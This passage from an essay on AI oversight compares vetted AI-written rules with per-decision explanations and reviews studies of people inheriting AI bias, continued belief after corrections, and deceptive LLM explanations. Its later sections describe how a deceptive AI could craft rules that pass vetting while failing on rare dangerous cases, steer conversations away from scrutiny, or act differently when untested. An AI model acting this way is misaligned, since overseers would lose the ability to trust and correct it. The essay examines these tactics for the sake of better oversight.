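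| Explanations | Expected cases under a faulty reason | Standard deviation | Chance of none | Chance of 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside each decision | 85 | 9 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Ten rules, unvetted | 100 | 95 | 35% | 26% |
| Ten rules, vetted | 6 | 24 | 94% | 0.1% |

The average of 6 is a little misleading, because an overseer would decide either no cases under a faulty rule or, about once in 18 times, 100 or more. Explanations of single decisions would match that average only if readers spotted 94% of the faulty ones. Such a rate may be possible when a mistake is as visible as a path crossing the wall of a maze, but it is far above 15%.

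Vetting also removes some good rules. On average it rejects 0.8 of the nine good rules along with most of the faulty one, which leaves about 172 cases with no rule at all. The overseer has to judge these unaided. If u is the overseer's accuracy on them, vetting helps with the 94 cases that a faulty rule would have governed and hurts with the 78 that a good rule would have governed. It breaks even when

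94 × (u − 0.5) = 78 × (0.8 − u),

which gives a u of about 64%. People in the hotel-review experiments were right only about 60% of the time when they worked alone after a tutorial, so deleting rules would not have made them more accurate overall. The trainer would do better to replace the rejected rules. It would take about 12 drafts on average to find ten rules that pass, and the expected number of cases under a faulty rule would still be only about 7.

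Testing ten rules takes 200 labelled cases, which is a lot of work to protect 1,000 decisions. But the same 200 cases would be enough if the rules governed 10,000 decisions, whereas explaining each decision separately would take 10,000 explanations, each of which would need checking. Reusing rules can also justify a stricter test. With 100 labelled cases per rule and a pass mark of 70, more than 99% of good rules would pass, while fewer than one in 10,000 rules no more accurate than a coin flip would.

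These figures assume that the labelled cases resemble the ones the overseer will face, which might not be true if the cases all came from Chicago hotels. They also assume that faulty rules are useless, when many would be mediocre. A rule that is right 65% of the time would pass the 20-case test 42% of the time. Real explanations can also fall between good and faulty, although the heat-map experiment hints that learners may gain almost nothing beyond a certain level of error.

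### When nobody knows the answers

For many tasks that need oversight, nobody has labelled cases, but a trainer can still ask experts to read the rules. If the experts caught only 15% of the faulty rules, the expected number of cases under a faulty rule would be 85, the same as for explanations of single decisions, but the standard deviation would be 88 instead of 9. In practice, experts have a large advantage with rules because there are only ten to read. In the time they would need to spend one minute on each of 1,000 explanations, they could spend 100 minutes on each rule. But the extra time is useful only if the experts can find evidence, and Clancey came to believe that a convincing reason for a rule does not prove it correct.

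Overseers sometimes find out soon afterward whether each decision was right. A trainer can then use the first 20 cases under a rule to test it, and can usually stop a rule that is no more accurate than a coin flip after those 20 cases instead of 100. But a bank that turns down a loan applicant does not learn whether the applicant would have repaid. In such work, an unvetted lesson could stay in use for years, so a decision-time explanation that people can check for themselves is probably safer.

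### Mistakes that everyone shares

Organisations often have several people judge the same case so that they can catch each other's mistakes. This works poorly if they all learned the same faulty rule. Suppose three overseers vote on a case. One follows a faulty rule that is right half the time, the other two are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are all independent. The majority is right 80% of the time, because either the other two are both right (0.64) or only one of them is right and the faulty rule is too (0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16). If all three follow the faulty rule, they always vote the same way and are right only 50% of the time. Their agreement may also make them more confident.

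An organisation could reduce this risk by teaching overseers from different materials, or by having some of them judge a sample of cases without the lesson. Concentrated mistakes are easier to trace, because once someone discovers that a rule is faulty, the organisation knows which 100 cases to reopen. When 85 faults are scattered among 1,000 explanations, it doesn't know which explanations contain them.

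Advice about single decisions can also cause shared mistakes if an AI keeps making the same error. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports an experiment in which 243 people diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether pictures showed more dark or light cells. For the first 60 pictures, two of the three groups saw recommendations from a simulated AI, which was wrong about all ten pictures with 60% dark cells and right about the rest. Everyone then judged 25 more pictures without the AI. The table gives the error rates on pictures with 60% dark cells.

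| Group | First 60 pictures | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with a warning that AI can be wrong or biased | 32% | 15% |
| No AI | 4% | 6% |

People who had used the AI without a warning went on making its mistake significantly more often than people who had never used it (p = 0.001). *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), which reports earlier experiments by the same researchers, found the same effect. The AI gave no reasons and nobody meant it to teach, but people learned its mistake from its answers. When the researchers showed pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, people who had used the AI also leaned towards its error.

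The warning may have helped. Once the AI was off, warned participants did not differ significantly from those without AI, but they did not differ significantly from unwarned participants either. In another experiment, with 198 people, the warning significantly reduced errors (p = 0.005). More than 80% of the participants who used the AI in the larger experiment said they had noticed it making mistakes, and they estimated its error rate quite accurately. Many of them therefore seem to have adopted an error from a system they knew to be fallible.

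The contrast in the invented example is weaker than it appears, because the standard deviation of 9 assumes that faults are unrelated. If one flaw in the AI spoils the explanations for a whole class of cases, the faults will cluster as they do under a rule, and people may repeat them after the AI is gone.

### Withdrawing a bad lesson

A trainer who discovers a faulty rule can tell everyone to stop using it, but people often keep using information after learning that it is false. *The psychological drivers of misinformation belief and its resistance to correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) calls this the continued influence effect. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes the standard experiment, in which people read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire and then read that the liquids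 were not the cause. When later asked what could have caused the explosions, many still mention the liquids, even though they remember the details of the report.

People may return to a false explanation after a correction because the correction leaves a gap. According to *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, people build a chain of causes, and if a correction removes one link without replacing it, they go back to the false cause because it still makes sense of the story. They may also remember the false claim but not the correction.

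Psychologists disagree about how to measure the success of corrections. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this result averaged two different effects. One is how much a correction helps, which researchers measure by comparing corrected people with people who saw only the misinformation. The other is how much misinformation persists, which they measure by comparing corrected people with people who never saw it. Chan and Albarracín had given persistence a negative sign, so an average near zero meant that the two effects were about equal, not that corrections did nothing. In their reply, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended the method but agreed that corrections help, by about 0.39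 standard deviations.

Someone withdrawing a lesson needs to measure both the benefit of correction, which shows whether the withdrawal is worth announcing, and the persistence of the lesson's influence, which shows whether people who took the lesson now do as well as people who never did. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found that misinformation still had a small average influence after correction (a correlation of −0.05).

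Faulty rules may be harder to remove than these averages suggest, because people practise them. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) reports that repetition makes false statements seem truer, and that the first few repetitions have the largest effect. Suppose a trainer withdraws a faulty rule after an overseer has used it on 40 of the 100 cases it covers, and the withdrawal halves its use from then on. The overseer will still apply it to 30 of the remaining 60 cases, for a total of 70.

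The same review suggests that corrections work best when they explain in detail why a claim is false and say what is true instead. A trainer who had taught that fake hotel reviews describe the bathroom should therefore withdraw the rule and explain that concrete details are more typical of genuine reviews. The trainer should also repeat the correction, because people forget it and drift back towards the old belief. Corrections rarely strengthen a false belief, so making them carries little risk. Public corrections often fail to reach the people who need them, but an employer usually knows who took a course and can contact them directly.

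### Explanations written to mislead

The faults in the example so far have been accidents. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of deliberately misleading explanations on 589 people in the United States. Each person rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI, and could then change the rating. Some people saw only a "true" or "false" label. Others also saw a reason, which the researchers produced by having GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, complete the words "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". About half of the feedback was deceptive, meaning it supported the wrong answer.

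| Effect on belief, in points | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

All four effects were statistically significant. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues, who had not planned this comparison, suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional, as false news often is. Ratings may also have had more room to move in the deceptive direction, since someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point but down by three.

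Bad logic made some of the deceptive explanations less convincing. For false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower when the reason, even if true, would not have proved the label (p = 0.02). The difference for true headlines was almost as large, at 0.31 points (p = 0.13), so the experiment does not clearly show that the two kinds of headline differ, although Danry and colleagues conclude that logic did not matter for true ones. The experiment is strong evidence that deceptive reasons make wrong answers more persuasive, but it measured only immediate changes of belief, so it does not show what people would learn from a deceptive lesson.

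*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI Systems* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, inadvertently shows that labels can be wrong too. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and classes an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange. A trainer who vetted rules against cases mislabelled like this would reject some good rules and keep some bad ones.

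Vetting would also work less well against deception than against honest mistakes. A deceptive AI could teach a rule that is right about 95 of its 100 cases and wrong about five dangerous ones. This rule would pass the 14-out-of-20 test almost every time, since it is more accurate than the good rules. The 20 labelled cases would have a 36% chance of including none of the dangerous kind. A trainer would need 59 labelled cases for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, a single failure would not look suspicious, because good rules also fail on one case in five. If trainers knew which kinds of case were dangerous, they could instead test those separately and keep the test cases hidden from the AI that writes the rules.

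Explanations of single decisions face no such test, and a deceptive AI could give false reasons only for the few decisions that mattered. A written lesson at least stays the same while people examine it.

### Models that teach people about themselves

Despite these risks, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that language models should take a much more active part in teaching, by helping people understand them through conversation. A model would keep track of what a person knows and misunderstands, offer explanations without being asked, and adjust them as the person learned. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers examine a model's internal workings without its help.

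Kim and colleagues mainly argue that unless models teach people through conversation, people will fall further behind as models improve. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a chess player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play, then set puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves could not ask it questions. Kim and colleagues also argue that researchers should develop these methods now, while most models are still cooperative. Their position paper uses hypothetical examples, so it offers no evidence that such conversations would work.

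Kim and colleagues concede that their approach is "less suitable for high-stakes safety situations with potentially deceptive models", and they think inspective methods may be better for finding hidden goals. A conversation may never touch on the behaviour that matters most, and a deceptive model could steer the conversation away from it. A model that tracks what a person understands would also be well placed to judge which falsehoods that person would miss.

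Kim and colleagues suggest one way to use conversation with a model that might be deceptive. Researchers could alter parts of the model's internal workings while asking it to explain what had changed, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could observe. This would work only if the researchers understood enough of the internal workings to recognise a contradiction. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that models often can't identify the causes of their own behaviour, so even a cooperative model could fail the test.

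As with LearnLM's chats, nobody could vet a personal conversation once and reuse it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model end each conversation with a summary that other people could check. Overseers taught in separate conversations might make fewer identical mistakes, but they could still pick up the same errors from the model if they all learned from the same one.

Lessons about a model are easier to test than lessons about a subject in that no expert has to label the test cases. Kim and colleagues propose checking whether a person can predict what the model will do with new inputs. Anyone with access to the model can run it to get the answers, so a trainer could test each claim on hundreds of cases, including rare and dangerous ones. The results would show whether the lesson was accurate for those cases. A deceptive model might behave differently when it was not being tested, so the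 trainer would also need to compare the lesson with records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use.
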